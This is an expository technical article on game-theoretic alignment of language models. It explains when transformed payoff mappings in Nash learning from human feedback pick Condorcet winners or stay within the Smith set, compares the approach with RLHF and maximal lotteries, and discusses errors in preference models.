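# Smith Consistency and Preference Matching in Game-Theoretic Alignment of Language Models

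## The preference game and the choice of its payoff

Game-theoretic alignment is a family of methods for training language models on human judgements, in which two versions of a model compete to give the response that people prefer. The training data is a large set of comparisons in which someone sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to give each response a numerical score and train the model to score highly. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed a method without the score, called NLHF. Each player's payoff is the fraction of people who prefer that player's response, and the equilibrium of the game serves as the trained model.

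In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025), Zhekun Shi, Kaizhao Liu, Qi Long, Weijie Su and Jiancong Xiao asked what happens when the payoff is some function of the fraction instead of the fraction itself. For continuous functions, they found the exact condition under which the model keeps to responses that majorities favour. They also proved that, in general, no smooth function makes the model reproduce the whole spread of human preferences. The paper reports no experiments.

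Shi and Liu, both at Peking University, are joint first authors, and a coin flip decided their order. The other three authors work at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper came out in May 2025, and a later version is dated August 1, 2025. Xiao's *Publications* list shows it as under review.

### Preference shares and rewards

For a given prompt, the preference share P(y ≻ y') is the fraction of people who prefer response y to response y'. The two shares of a pair add up to 1, and a response compared with itself gets 1/2 by convention. Take a population with three responses to judge, in which 40% of people rank them y1, y2, y3, another 20% rank them y2, y3, y1, and the remaining 40% rank them y3, y1, y2. Everyone except the 20% puts y1 above y2, so P(y1 ≻ y2) = 0.8. The other shares follow in the same way:

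| Share who prefer the row to the column | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| y2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| y3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

One response beats another when more than half of the population prefers it. Here y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, and y3 beats y1, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Each individual ranks the responses from best to worst, and the cycle appears only when these rankings are combined.

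RLHF starts from the assumption that each response has a single number attached to it, its reward r(y), and that preference shares follow from the rewards. The usual form of the assumption is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model:

P(y ≻ y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y')))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of zero gives a share of 0.5, and a gap of log 4, about 1.39, gives 0.8. Developers fit the rewards to the comparisons and then train a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible responses, to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is τ times the policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a closed-form solution in which the trained policy's probability for each response y is the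 reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/τ), with the results rescaled to sum to 1. As τ shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward.

No reward can match the majority preferences among the three responses above, because it would have to satisfy r(y1) > r(y2) > r(y3) > r(y1). The fitting procedure still assigns each response a reward. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem, with a long history in statistics, that BTL fitting with unlimited data ranks responses by the average share of people who prefer them to a randomly drawn response (in voting terms, their Borda score). If all comparisons are equally common, the averages here are 0.57 for y1, 0.50 for y3 and 0.43 for y2. The fitted rewards are roughly 0.27, 0 and −0.27 in that order, which implies that 57% of people prefer y1 to y3, when only 40% do. RLHF without its penalty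 would then give y1 every time, although 60% of the population prefers y3.

The same five authors had already worked out when this trouble arises. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (March 2025), which Xiao lists as under major revision at the *Annals of Statistics*, uses a weaker requirement than the BTL model. A reward captures the majority preferences if r(y) > r(y') whenever y beats y', regardless of the size of the majority. Liu and coauthors proved that, without ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules out such a reward by the argument just given. Without cycles or ties, majority preference ranks the responses from top to bottom, and any reward that decreases down the ranking captures it.

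With three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produced a cycle in the paper's simulation. If at least three people draw their rankings at random from a Luce model (a version of the BTL model for whole rankings) with bounded weights, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This theorem is somewhat less damaging to RLHF than it sounds, because it counts a cycle anywhere in the set, including one among responses so poor that no sensible training method would choose them.

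### The game

Munos and colleagues replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses together and estimates the preference share directly. Such a model can represent a cycle. They then extended the share from responses to policies: P(π ≻ π') is the average share when y comes from policy π and y' from policy π'. The training objective is

π* = arg max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

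The developers want the model to have the policy π* that does as well as possible against its most damaging opponent. The first player receives P(π ≻ π') and the second receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'), so one player's gain is always the other's loss. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use π*, meaning that neither can do better by switching.

In the three-response population, a policy that always gives the same response does badly. Against constant y1 the opponent plays y3 and gets 0.6, and against constant y2 the opponent plays y1 and gets 0.8. Since the two players are in the same position, each can guarantee itself 1/2, so π* must score at least 1/2 against every single response. Write p1, p2 and p3 for its probabilities, and count each share by its distance from 1/2:

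- Against y1, the policy gains 0.1 when it plays y3 and loses 0.3 when it plays y2, so p3 ≥ 3·p2.
- Against y2, it gains 0.3 from y1 and loses 0.1 from y3, so 3·p1 ≥ p3.
- Against y3, it gains 0.1 from y2 and loses 0.1 from y1, so p2 ≥ p1.

Together, the inequalities give 3·p1 ≥ p3 ≥ 3·p2 ≥ 3·p1, so all four terms must be equal. The only equilibrium is therefore (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). As a check, y1 scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.5 against this policy.

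People's first choices split 40, 20 and 40, yet y3 gets 60%. In a three-way cycle, each response receives a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so y3's weight is large because y1 beats y2 by a wide margin. The wider that margin, the more a policy that sometimes plays y2 must also play y3, the only response that beats y1, to offset its losses. A mixed policy of this kind gives several responses positive probability, but those probabilities are not the shares of people who favor each response.

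Munos and colleagues argued that the equilibrium fits diverse preferences better than RLHF does. In their example, the population has three types of people, each with one firm opinion about one pair of responses and no preference otherwise. With equal numbers of each type, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. If one type becomes slightly rarer, the probabilities shift slightly. RLHF would always give one response if that type were slightly rarer, and always a different one if it were slightly more common. The example makes a good case for using a game instead of a reward, but it is not relevant to whether the raw preference share is the right payoff.

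### Other payoffs

Shi and colleagues take up that question by applying a payoff mapping Ψ to the preference share before the players collect:

max over π of min over π' of the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), with y from π and y' from π'

Here Ψ can be any function from [0, 1] to the real numbers and need not be increasing. A Nash solution is any policy that the first player uses at an equilibrium. The definition must specify the player because, for a general Ψ, the game can favour one side and the two players' policies may differ. Adding a constant to every payoff does not change the solutions, so Ψ(t) = t and Ψ(t) = t − 1/2 describe the same training problem.

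The identity, Ψ(t) = t, gives NLHF. The log-odds, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1−t)), gives RLHF without its penalty term, at least when the BTL model holds. Under that model, the log-odds of the share equals r(y) − r(y'), so the first player's expected payoff is the mean reward of π minus the mean reward of π'. The opponent cannot affect the mean reward of π, so the first player does best by maximising it. When the BTL model fails, the log-odds game still makes sense as long as no share is exactly 0 or 1. In the three-response population, log 4 and log 1.5 replace the margins 0.3 and 0.1. This is a fairly drastic change of payoff, but the solution moves by only a few percentage points, to about (0.185, 0.185, 0.63).

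The choice of Ψ also matters in practice because developers never have the true shares, only a neural network's estimates of them. If the network tends to output 0.7 when the true share is 0.8, training on its output amounts to playing the game with a distorted payoff. Shi and colleagues also allow Ψ to be random, to cover noise. A theorem that holds for many choices of Ψ therefore also shows which estimation errors are harmless. The analogy is imperfect because a fixed Ψ assigns the same payoff to all pairs with the same true share, while a network's errors will depend on the texts being compared.

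The idea of transforming the share comes from Azar and coauthors, whose ΨPO framework did not involve a game. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) states their objective as maximising the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) minus the KL penalty, where Ψ is non-decreasing, y comes from the policy in training and y' from a fixed policy μ. Azar and coauthors used this framework to diagnose overfitting. When Ψ is the log-odds, it grows without limit as the share approaches 1, so a near-unanimous comparison can outweigh the penalty. Setting Ψ to the identity avoids this problem and gave them a new training method, IPO.

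ΨPO differs from the game in that its opponent is fixed. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the IPO solution as an explicit function of the preference shares, the reference model and the distribution that supplies the comparison responses. If that distribution is uniform over y1, y2 and y3 and the penalty is negligible, IPO maximises the average share and always gives y1, as RLHF did. An opponent free to adapt would play y3. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) motivates the game on the grounds that an equilibrium policy should depend less on the policy that generated the data.

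### Majority winners and the Smith set

Shi and colleagues compare payoffs using standards from voting theory. A Condorcet winning response beats every other response. There can be at most one, and the three-response population has none. If we add a fourth response, y4, which 55% of the people in each group rank first and the rest rank last, it beats each of the others by 0.55 to 0.45 and is therefore the Condorcet winning response. The cycle among y1, y2 and y3 remains, however, so there is still no reward that captures the majority preferences.

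Suppose instead that only 45% rank y4 first. Each of the other three now beats it, but they still form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winning response. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. In this example it is {y1, y2, y3}, and when a Condorcet winning response exists, it contains only that response. Liu and coauthors showed that, without ties, the responses divide into tiers in exactly one way. Each tier is a single response or a cycle, every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one, and the top tier is the Smith set. They also proved that NLHF with the raw share as payoff is Smith consistent, meaning that every Nash solution puts probability only on the Smith set.

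These results need the no-tie assumption, that no two distinct responses split the population exactly in half. Shi and colleagues call it minimal because, they argue, an odd number of labellers cannot tie and a more precise comparison can settle any tie. But an odd number of labellers can still tie if some of them don't judge the pair or call it a draw. The assumption seems least natural for paraphrases of the same answer, which Halpern and colleagues expect to be common among responses sampled from a language model.

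The theorems also assume that there are finitely many responses, that the policy can take any distribution over them, and that training reaches the equilibrium exactly, without KL regularisation. Real training keeps the KL penalty, and Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, also draws the opponent's responses from a mixture of the current policy and the initial model. When the penalty's weight τ is positive, the equilibrium policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce, including those outside the Smith set. Smith consistency is therefore a property of the limit as τ goes to zero.

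## When the game picks the majority winner and when it mixes responses

Shi and colleagues want the model to always give the Condorcet winning response if the population has one. They call a payoff mapping Condorcet consistent if this response, whenever it exists, is the only Nash solution. If there is no winning response, they want a mixed policy, because whichever single response the model gave, a majority would prefer another.

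### With a majority winner

Theorem 3.1 of their paper gives the exact condition. A payoff mapping Ψ is Condorcet consistent if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2.

A majority win must pay at least as much as a tie, and a majority loss must pay strictly less.

To see that this is enough, suppose y1 beats every other response, and let V be the first player's expected payoff at an equilibrium. The first player could always give y1 and earn at least Ψ(1/2) whatever the opponent did, so V is at least Ψ(1/2). But the opponent could also always give y1. Every other response loses to y1, so if the first player's policy ever gives one of them, V must be strictly below Ψ(1/2). That is a contradiction, so the policy must give y1 with probability 1.

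To show that the condition is also necessary, two responses suffice. Let a share t above 1/2 prefer y1 to y2. We can shift the payoffs so that Ψ(1/2) = 0. The first player's payoffs are then:

| First player gives | Opponent gives y1 | Opponent gives y2 |
|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0 | Ψ(t) |
| y2 | Ψ(1−t) | 0 |

If Ψ(t) is negative, the opponent's best reply to y1 is y2. The first player would then do better by switching to y2, so always giving y1 is not part of an equilibrium. If neither Ψ(t) nor Ψ(1−t) is negative, always giving y2 guarantees the first player 0, the same as always giving y1, so y1 cannot be the only solution. The only remaining case is Ψ(t) ≥ 0 and Ψ(1−t) < 0. Since t could be any share above 1/2, this is the condition in the theorem.

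Ψ need not be increasing. A mapping that assigns 5 to a share of 0.55 and 1 to a share of 0.95 can qualify, and so can one that assigns wins the same value as a tie and losses a lower value. A preference model's percentages can be badly wrong without doing harm here, as long as the model identifies the majority correctly in every comparison.

Condorcet consistency is a strict requirement, and it is not obviously desirable for questions of opinion. In the earlier example, 55% of people rank response y4 first and 45% rank it last. Under every payoff that meets the condition, the model always gives y4, so 45% of people always get the response they like least.

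### Without one

Theorem 3.2 adds an assumption, that Ψ is continuous at 1/2. Given that and Condorcet consistency, every Nash solution is mixed in the absence of a winning response if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

Winning by a given margin must raise the payoff above its value at a tie by at least as much as losing by that margin lowers it. The raw preference share meets this condition with equality, which Smith consistency also requires.

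To prove sufficiency, suppose the first player always gives a single response y at an equilibrium. If the first player copied the opponent's policy instead, each pair of responses would come up equally often in either order, so by the inequality the average payoff would be at least Ψ(1/2). The equilibrium payoff is therefore at least Ψ(1/2). But y is not a Condorcet winning response, so some other response beats it, and the opponent can hold the payoff below Ψ(1/2) by giving that response, which is a contradiction.

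The inequality fails when losses weigh more than wins. Let Ψ(t) = t − 1/2 for wins and 3(t − 1/2) for losses. This mapping is continuous and Condorcet consistent. Now take three responses that beat each other in a cycle, each by 0.6 to 0.4, and a fourth response y4 that loses to all three, but only by 0.51 to 0.49. Suppose the opponent mixes the three cycle members evenly:

- A cycle member ties a third of the time, wins 0.1 a third of the time and loses 0.3 a third of the time, for an average of about −0.067.
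- y4 loses every time, but each loss costs only 3 × 0.01, so it earns −0.03.

The best reply to this opponent is therefore to always give y4, and any policy that sometimes gives a cycle member earns less. Always giving y4 also guarantees −0.03 against every opponent. So y4 is the unique Nash solution, even though a majority prefers each of the other three responses to it. The player is in effect loss-averse and accepts a small certain loss to avoid a fair bet.

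The failure occurs only when y4 is nearly as popular as its rivals. With these payoffs, it disappears once the others beat y4 with probability above about 0.522, and the solution becomes the even mix of the three. More generally, suppose losses have weight λ, the cycle members beat each other with probability 1/2 + c, and they beat y4 with probability 1/2 + d. The game then picks y4 whenever λd < (λ − 1)c/3. For any λ above 1, some small enough d satisfies this. With λ = 1.1 and c = 0.1, the game picks y4 only if the others beat it with probability below about 0.503. The general necessity proof uses the same four-response game and lets the margin over y4 shrink to zero. A slightly lopsided payoff therefore breaks the guarantee only in populations with very close contests.

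This argument needs continuity, because it relies on a narrow loss having a payoff only slightly below a tie's. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample without continuity, a step function that assigns one payoff to every loss, a higher one to a tie, and one at least as high as a tie's to every win. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −3. The inequality fails badly, yet every Nash solution is still mixed when there is no winning response. A single response that some rival beats guarantees only −3. But against any opponent, the first player can average more than −3 by giving one of the opponent's own responses, because the two will then tie some of the time.

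### How often a winner exists

Whether a trained model mixes its responses therefore depends largely on how often a winning response exists. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, which the *Annals of Statistics* has since accepted, has a theorem on this. Liu and coauthors suppose that m labelers each rank n responses at random by the Luce model. Every response has a fixed positive weight. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay between two positive bounds and m is at least 3, the probability that some response beats all the others falls as

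n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For three labelers this is roughly 1/√n, and for five it is n^(−2/3). The result survives some labelers who rank however they like, provided that those who follow the model are enough of a majority. With five labelers, one can be arbitrary.

For equal weights, where all rankings are equally likely, *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) derives a limiting formula for any odd number of voters. With three voters and n responses, the probability is about 2.78/√n, or 28% for 100 responses and 3% for 10,000. Liu and coauthors' explicit upper bound is much looser. Even with equal weights and three labelers, it drops below 1 only when n exceeds roughly 10^30, so their simulations are a better guide to realistic cases, and they match the predicted rate.

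One clearly better response does not solve this problem when weights are bounded, because with enough rivals a labeler is unlikely to rank it first. Suppose one response has ten times the weight of each of the others. Among 10 responses, a labeler ranks it first with probability 10/19, or 53%, and with three labelers it is the winning response at least 54% of the time. Among 1,000 responses, a labeler ranks it first only 1% of the time.

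It is doubtful how much this result applies to real preferences, mainly because the theorem fixes the number of labelers and lets the number of responses grow. In an unlimited population that follows a single Luce model, the share who prefer y to y' is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the BTL model, and the response with the largest weight beats all the others. Winners are therefore scarce in the theorem because a handful of people judge a huge number of responses. The preference game uses shares of the whole population, and under this model those shares would nearly always produce a winner. Liu and coauthors leave open what happens when the numbers of labelers and responses grow together. Real populations contain groups with different tastes, which can produce cycles at any population size, but the theorem does not rely on this.

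Independent random rankings are also a poor description of how people judge. Sauermann expects winners to be more common in practice, because some options are better than others and most people will notice. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls independent random rankings highly unrealistic. It cites simulations with 15 voters and a spatial model of preferences common in political science, in which a winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with 50. Structure in preferences can also make winners less common. Sauermann showed that if each voter's ranking is a random rotation of one fixed circular order, three voters have a winner only about 3% of the time with 100 alternatives, the lowest probability that any distribution of rankings allows.

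Many language model outputs are paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues note that labelers may have minor idiosyncratic preferences among these paraphrases. A winning response has to beat its own paraphrases as well as the rival answers. One answer could easily beat all others by a wide margin while its paraphrases form a cycle. The Nash solution would then be mixed, as the theorem implies, but the model would only be varying its phrasing. A mixed policy is therefore weak evidence that a model represents a diversity of views.

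### What RLHF does instead

RLHF can miss the winning response even when majority preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and coauthors, two of five labelers rank the responses y1, y2, y3 from best to worst, and the other three rank them y3, y1, y2. Response y3 beats each rival by 0.6 to 0.4, but all five labelers prefer y1 to y2. When all pairs are equally common, BTL fitting ranks responses by their average preference share against their rivals, which is 0.7 for y1, 0.6 for y3 and 0.2 for y2. So y1 gets the highest reward, and fully optimised RLHF always gives y1. Some rewards would capture the majority preferences, with y3 on top, but BTL fitting doesn't produce them. Without y2 in the comparison set, RLHF would pick y3.

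Choosing y1 may be defensible, since nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five rank y3 last. Halpern and colleagues describe the average-share rule (the Borda rule) as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those backed by a narrower majority, and they note the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that a large group with a strong preference can end up dissatisfied because averaging dilutes that preference. The example proves that RLHF is not Condorcet consistent, but whether that counts against RLHF depends on how much one minds a 60% majority overruling the rest.

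In June 2025, the same five researchers published a partial defence of RLHF. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, asked why the method works so well if it violates such basic voting principles. Their answer is that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. If exactly one labeler judges each pair of responses, every share in the data is 0 or 1, and a response's average share is just the fraction of its comparisons that it won. A response that beats all the others has won every comparison, so it gets the highest reward. (Strictly speaking, no finite rewards are optimal in this case, because raising the reward of a response that never loses always improves the fit. The winner still comes out on top.)

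But this is the winner among the collected labels, which may not be the winner in the population. If each of the three pairs goes to one of the same five labelers, drawn independently at random, y1 always beats y2, and y3 beats each rival with probability 0.6. So y3 wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, y1 wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. RLHF would pick y3, the population's winner, less often than y1. The theorem is correct, but it seems a weak explanation of RLHF's success. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, which probably pulls its rewards back towards population averages and so brings back the original problem.

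Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental", a by-product of labelling costs. For data with several labels per pair, they recommend replacing each pair's labels with the majority label before fitting the reward. The fitted rewards then rank responses by the number of rivals they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the five-labeler example, y3 beats two rivals, y1 beats one and y2 beats none, so RLHF picks y3. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this approach needs many more labelers and much more data, but Halpern and colleagues say many prominent systems already train on majority-vote labels.

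The change makes RLHF Condorcet consistent, but RLHF still behaves differently from the game when there is no Condorcet winner. In a three-way cycle, each response beats one of the other two, so all three get the same reward. With the KL penalty, the model keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the three responses. It still mixes them, but the proportions don't depend on the sizes of the majorities.

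## When the game stays inside the Smith set

Condorcet consistency restricts the model only when some response beats all the others. When no such response exists, the mixing condition guarantees that the model gives more than one response, but these could include some that every good answer beats. Smith consistency rules this out by requiring every Nash solution to put probability only on the Smith set.

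Theorem 4.2 of Shi and colleagues gives the exact condition for payoff mappings that are continuous at 1/2. The game is Smith consistent if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2.

The equation, called antisymmetry, requires a win by some margin to raise the payoff above a tie's by exactly as much as a loss by that margin lowers it. Such mappings are easy to construct by assigning any values below the tie's to the losing shares and mirroring them for the winning shares. The raw preference share and its log-odds both satisfy the condition. The log-odds game is RLHF's objective without the assumption that a reward exists, so dropping that assumption is enough to make the objective Smith consistent.

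### Why antisymmetry is enough

If we shift the payoffs so that a tie is worth 0, antisymmetry means that the payoff of y against y' is minus the payoff of y' against y. When a policy plays against itself, these payoffs cancel and the average is 0. The first player can get 0 by copying the opponent's policy, and the opponent can hold the payoff to 0 by copying the first player's, so the expected payoff at equilibrium is 0.

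Suppose the first player's equilibrium policy sometimes gives a response outside the Smith set. Let the opponent copy only the part of that policy that lies inside the set, rescaled to sum to 1. (If no part lies inside, the opponent can give any member of the set.) When the first player gives a member of the set, both players follow the same policy, so the average payoff is 0. When the first player gives an outside response, it loses to whatever the opponent gives, so the payoff is negative. The overall average is therefore below 0, which contradicts the equilibrium payoff.

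### Why wins can't count for more than losses

The loss-averse game in the previous section shows that losses can't count for more than wins if the solution is to stay inside the Smith set. Its solution was a response outside the set that lost narrowly to all three members of a cycle. Giving wins more weight than losses can also put the solution outside the set, but the counterexample needs six responses.

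Let Ψ(t) = 3(t − 1/2) for wins and t − 1/2 for losses. This mapping is continuous, it is Condorcet consistent, and it always produces a mixed policy when there is no winning response. Take two cycles of three responses. Within each cycle the responses beat one another by 0.6 to 0.4, and every response in the upper cycle beats every response in the lower one by 0.51 to 0.49. The Smith set is the upper cycle. If each player picks a cycle and mixes its members evenly, the first player's average payoffs are:

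| First player's cycle | Opponent in upper cycle | Opponent in lower cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.067 | 0.03 |
| Lower | −0.01 | 0.067 |

Two players in the same cycle tie a third of the time, and otherwise the first player is equally likely to win 0.3 or lose 0.1, which averages 0.067. So the first player wants to be in the same cycle as the opponent, and the opponent wants to be in the other one. Neither can afford to be predictable. The first player's best policy makes the two columns equal:

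0.067p − 0.01(1−p) = 0.03p + 0.067(1−p)

where p is the probability of the upper cycle. The solution is p ≈ 0.68, so the model gives responses from the lower cycle about 32% of the time. This is the only Nash solution. It guarantees the first player 0.042, whereas an even mix of the upper cycle guarantees only 0.03.

As in the loss-averse game, the failure occurs only when contests are close. The lower cycle's share of the solution is zero once the upper cycle beats it with probability above about 0.522, and approaches a half as the margin between the cycles shrinks to zero. Shi and colleagues prove necessity by taking this limit, and their proof requires continuity for the same reason as the earlier one.

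A discontinuous payoff can be Smith consistent without being antisymmetric. Shi and colleagues prove that if a payoff assigns one value to every win, one to every tie and one to every loss, regardless of the margin, it is Smith consistent as long as a win is worth more than a tie and a tie more than a loss. Suppose a win is worth 3, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In the two-cycle game, an upper response then earns 3, the highest possible payoff, against anything in the lower cycle, so the first player has no reason to leave the upper cycle.

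### Different policies inside the same set

The theorem says where the probability goes but very little about how the model divides it. In the population from the first section whose first choices split 40/20/40, all three responses are in the Smith set, so every policy satisfies the requirement. Four antisymmetric payoffs give quite different solutions:

| Payoff | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
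| Win or lose, ignoring the margin | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Raw preference share | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Log-odds | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.63 |
| Cube of the majority margin | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.931 |

Let a be the payoff for a share of 0.8 minus the payoff for a tie, and let b be the same difference for a share of 0.6. Then y3's probability is a/(a + 2b). If the payoff increases with the share, this probability can take any value strictly between 1/3 and 1. Developers also get the win-or-lose row if they replace each pair's labels with the majority label before playing the game.

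A solution can also leave out members of the Smith set. Liu and coauthors show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that this can happen when the set has four members, but not when it has three. In their example, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y4, y3 beats y1 and y4, and y4 beats y1, each by two to one. The four responses form a cycle, so all of them are in the Smith set, but the only equilibrium gives y1, y2 and y3 probability one third each and y4 probability zero. Since all the majorities are the same size, every antisymmetric payoff that ranks wins above losses gives the same result.

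Liu and coauthors treat the omission as a weakness because the equilibrium overlooks some preferences. Here it looks more like a merit, since y3 does at least as well as y4 against every response and also beats y4 directly. Three people with the rankings y3 > y4 > y1 > y2, y2 > y3 > y4 > y1, and y1 > y2 > y3 > y4 would produce the same pattern of majorities. All three prefer y3 to y4, yet y4 is still in the Smith set.

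### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists knew about the raw-share game long before anyone used it to train a language model. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over alternatives whose expected majority margin against any other distribution is never negative. Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved that the NLHF solution is a maximal lottery. Their version allows for indifference by counting each indifferent person as half a vote for each response.

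They also trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons among red, green and blue. With cyclic preferences, the model trained by self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. Another test used the five-labeler example from the previous section, with colours as the responses. Adding green, which nobody ranked first, switched RLHF's answer from blue to red, but the game's answer stayed blue. Green is outside the Smith set, and adding such a response can't change the solution of an antisymmetric game. The experiment has one prompt and three one-word answers, so it mainly checks that the training algorithm finds the equilibrium.

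According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, Fishburn's definition allowed the payoff to be any odd function of the majority margin, meaning that reversing the margin's sign reverses the payoff's sign without changing its size. This is the same requirement as antisymmetry, so by Theorem 4.2, a continuous payoff is Smith consistent exactly when it belongs to Fishburn's family and gives every loss a negative value.

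Something beyond Smith consistency is needed to single out the raw share. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig do it with two axioms:

- Population-consistency: if two separate groups of people would both choose a certain lottery, the two groups together should choose it as well.
- Composition-consistency: if everyone ranks a set of variants next to one another, the set should get the probability that a single variant would get alone, divided as if the variants were the only options.

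They proved that, under mild conditions, maximal lotteries based on the raw margin are the only rule that satisfies both. Their model describes an electorate by the fraction of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended the result to finite numbers of voters. The theorem requires an unlimited supply of possible alternatives, and Brandl and Brandt report that other rules satisfy both axioms when the supply is finite. They also note that the maximal lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd.

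Composition-consistency doesn't distinguish between the payoffs in the table, because all antisymmetric payoffs satisfy it. Exact variants of an answer get the same payoff against any other answer, so the game splits into a contest between answers and a contest between variants of the same answer. This avoids a problem Halpern and colleagues describe in reward models, where adding paraphrases of an answer can change the rewards. But the axiom applies only if every labeler ranks the paraphrases next to each other, which will rarely happen with real paraphrases.

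Population-consistency is therefore the condition that selects the payoff. The win-or-lose payoff fails it. Suppose the 40/20/40 population is merged with a second group of equal size, in which a third of people rank the responses y2, y1, y3, a third rank them y1, y3, y2, and a third rank them y3, y2, y1. The cycle runs in opposite directions in the two groups, and the win-or-lose payoff gives equal thirds in both. In the merged population, however, y1 beats y2 with 0.567 and y3 with 0.533, so the model always gives y1. The raw share can't fail in this way, because merged shares are weighted averages of the groups' shares. A policy that scores at least 1/2 against every response in both groups therefore also does so in the merged population.

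With the log-odds payoff, violations can be tiny. For example, two equal groups that both give y3 exactly 50% can merge into a population that gives it 49.6%. Cubed margins violate the axiom only when there are at least four alternatives. The axiom also applies only when two groups have exactly the same solution, which will be rare for mixed policies. So although the axiom is an elegant argument for the raw share, it is probably not a pressing concern for a developer.

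Population-consistency alone would allow a very different rule, random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite response. In the example, this produces a 40/20/40 split. Random dictatorship isn't Smith consistent, because it would sometimes give a response that 45% of people rank first and the rest rank last, even though every other response beats it.

### Errors in learned preference models

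In practice, a network estimates the payoffs. Shi and colleagues conclude that the game remains Smith consistent if the network gets every majority right and its estimates for the two orders of a pair add up to 1. They argue this by applying a single Ψ to every true share, although real errors differ from pair to pair.

The sufficiency proof doesn't require the same Ψ for every pair. It requires only that the two payoffs of each pair lie equally far above and below the payoff for a tie, and that responses outside the Smith set lose to those inside it. Both conditions can hold even when the network's error differs from pair to pair. The network needs to get the majority right only when it compares a member of the set with an outsider. Wrong majorities among members or among outsiders don't put any probability outside the set, although errors among members can considerably change how the probability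 is divided within it.

Those comparisons may still be hard to get right. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy may rest on margins too slim to distinguish from noise, where a small error reverses the ordering. If 51% of people prefer one response, it takes nearly 10,000 independent labels for the sample majority to be right 97.5% of the time. For a 60% majority, fewer than 100 are enough. Ahmed and colleagues choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across all preference models within a set distance of the estimated one.

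Antisymmetry is the other requirement, and Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee it, including the one in Munos and colleagues' original paper. The damage depends heavily on the form of the error. Suppose the trained player's response always comes first in the network's input, and the network adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The first of two identical responses then gets a share of 62%. This bias is large, but it raises the shares for wins, losses and ties by similar amounts. True shares of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.712 and 0.524, and their average, 0.618, is close to the new value of a tie, 0.622. In the game with a three-way cycle and a fourth response that loses to all its members, the trained player would pick the fourth response only if it lost by less than about 0.503 to 0.497.

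Shi and colleagues suggest fixing the estimate for identical responses at 1/2. Doing this without correcting the other estimates can make the equilibrium much worse. Suppose 60% of people prefer y1 to y2, and the estimates come from the same biased network. The first player now gets 0.712 for y1 against y2, 0.524 for y2 against y1, and only 0.5 when both players give the same response, so it gains by differing from the opponent. At equilibrium it gives y1, the majority's choice, just 10% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the estimate of 0.524 wrongly implies that a majority prefers y2.

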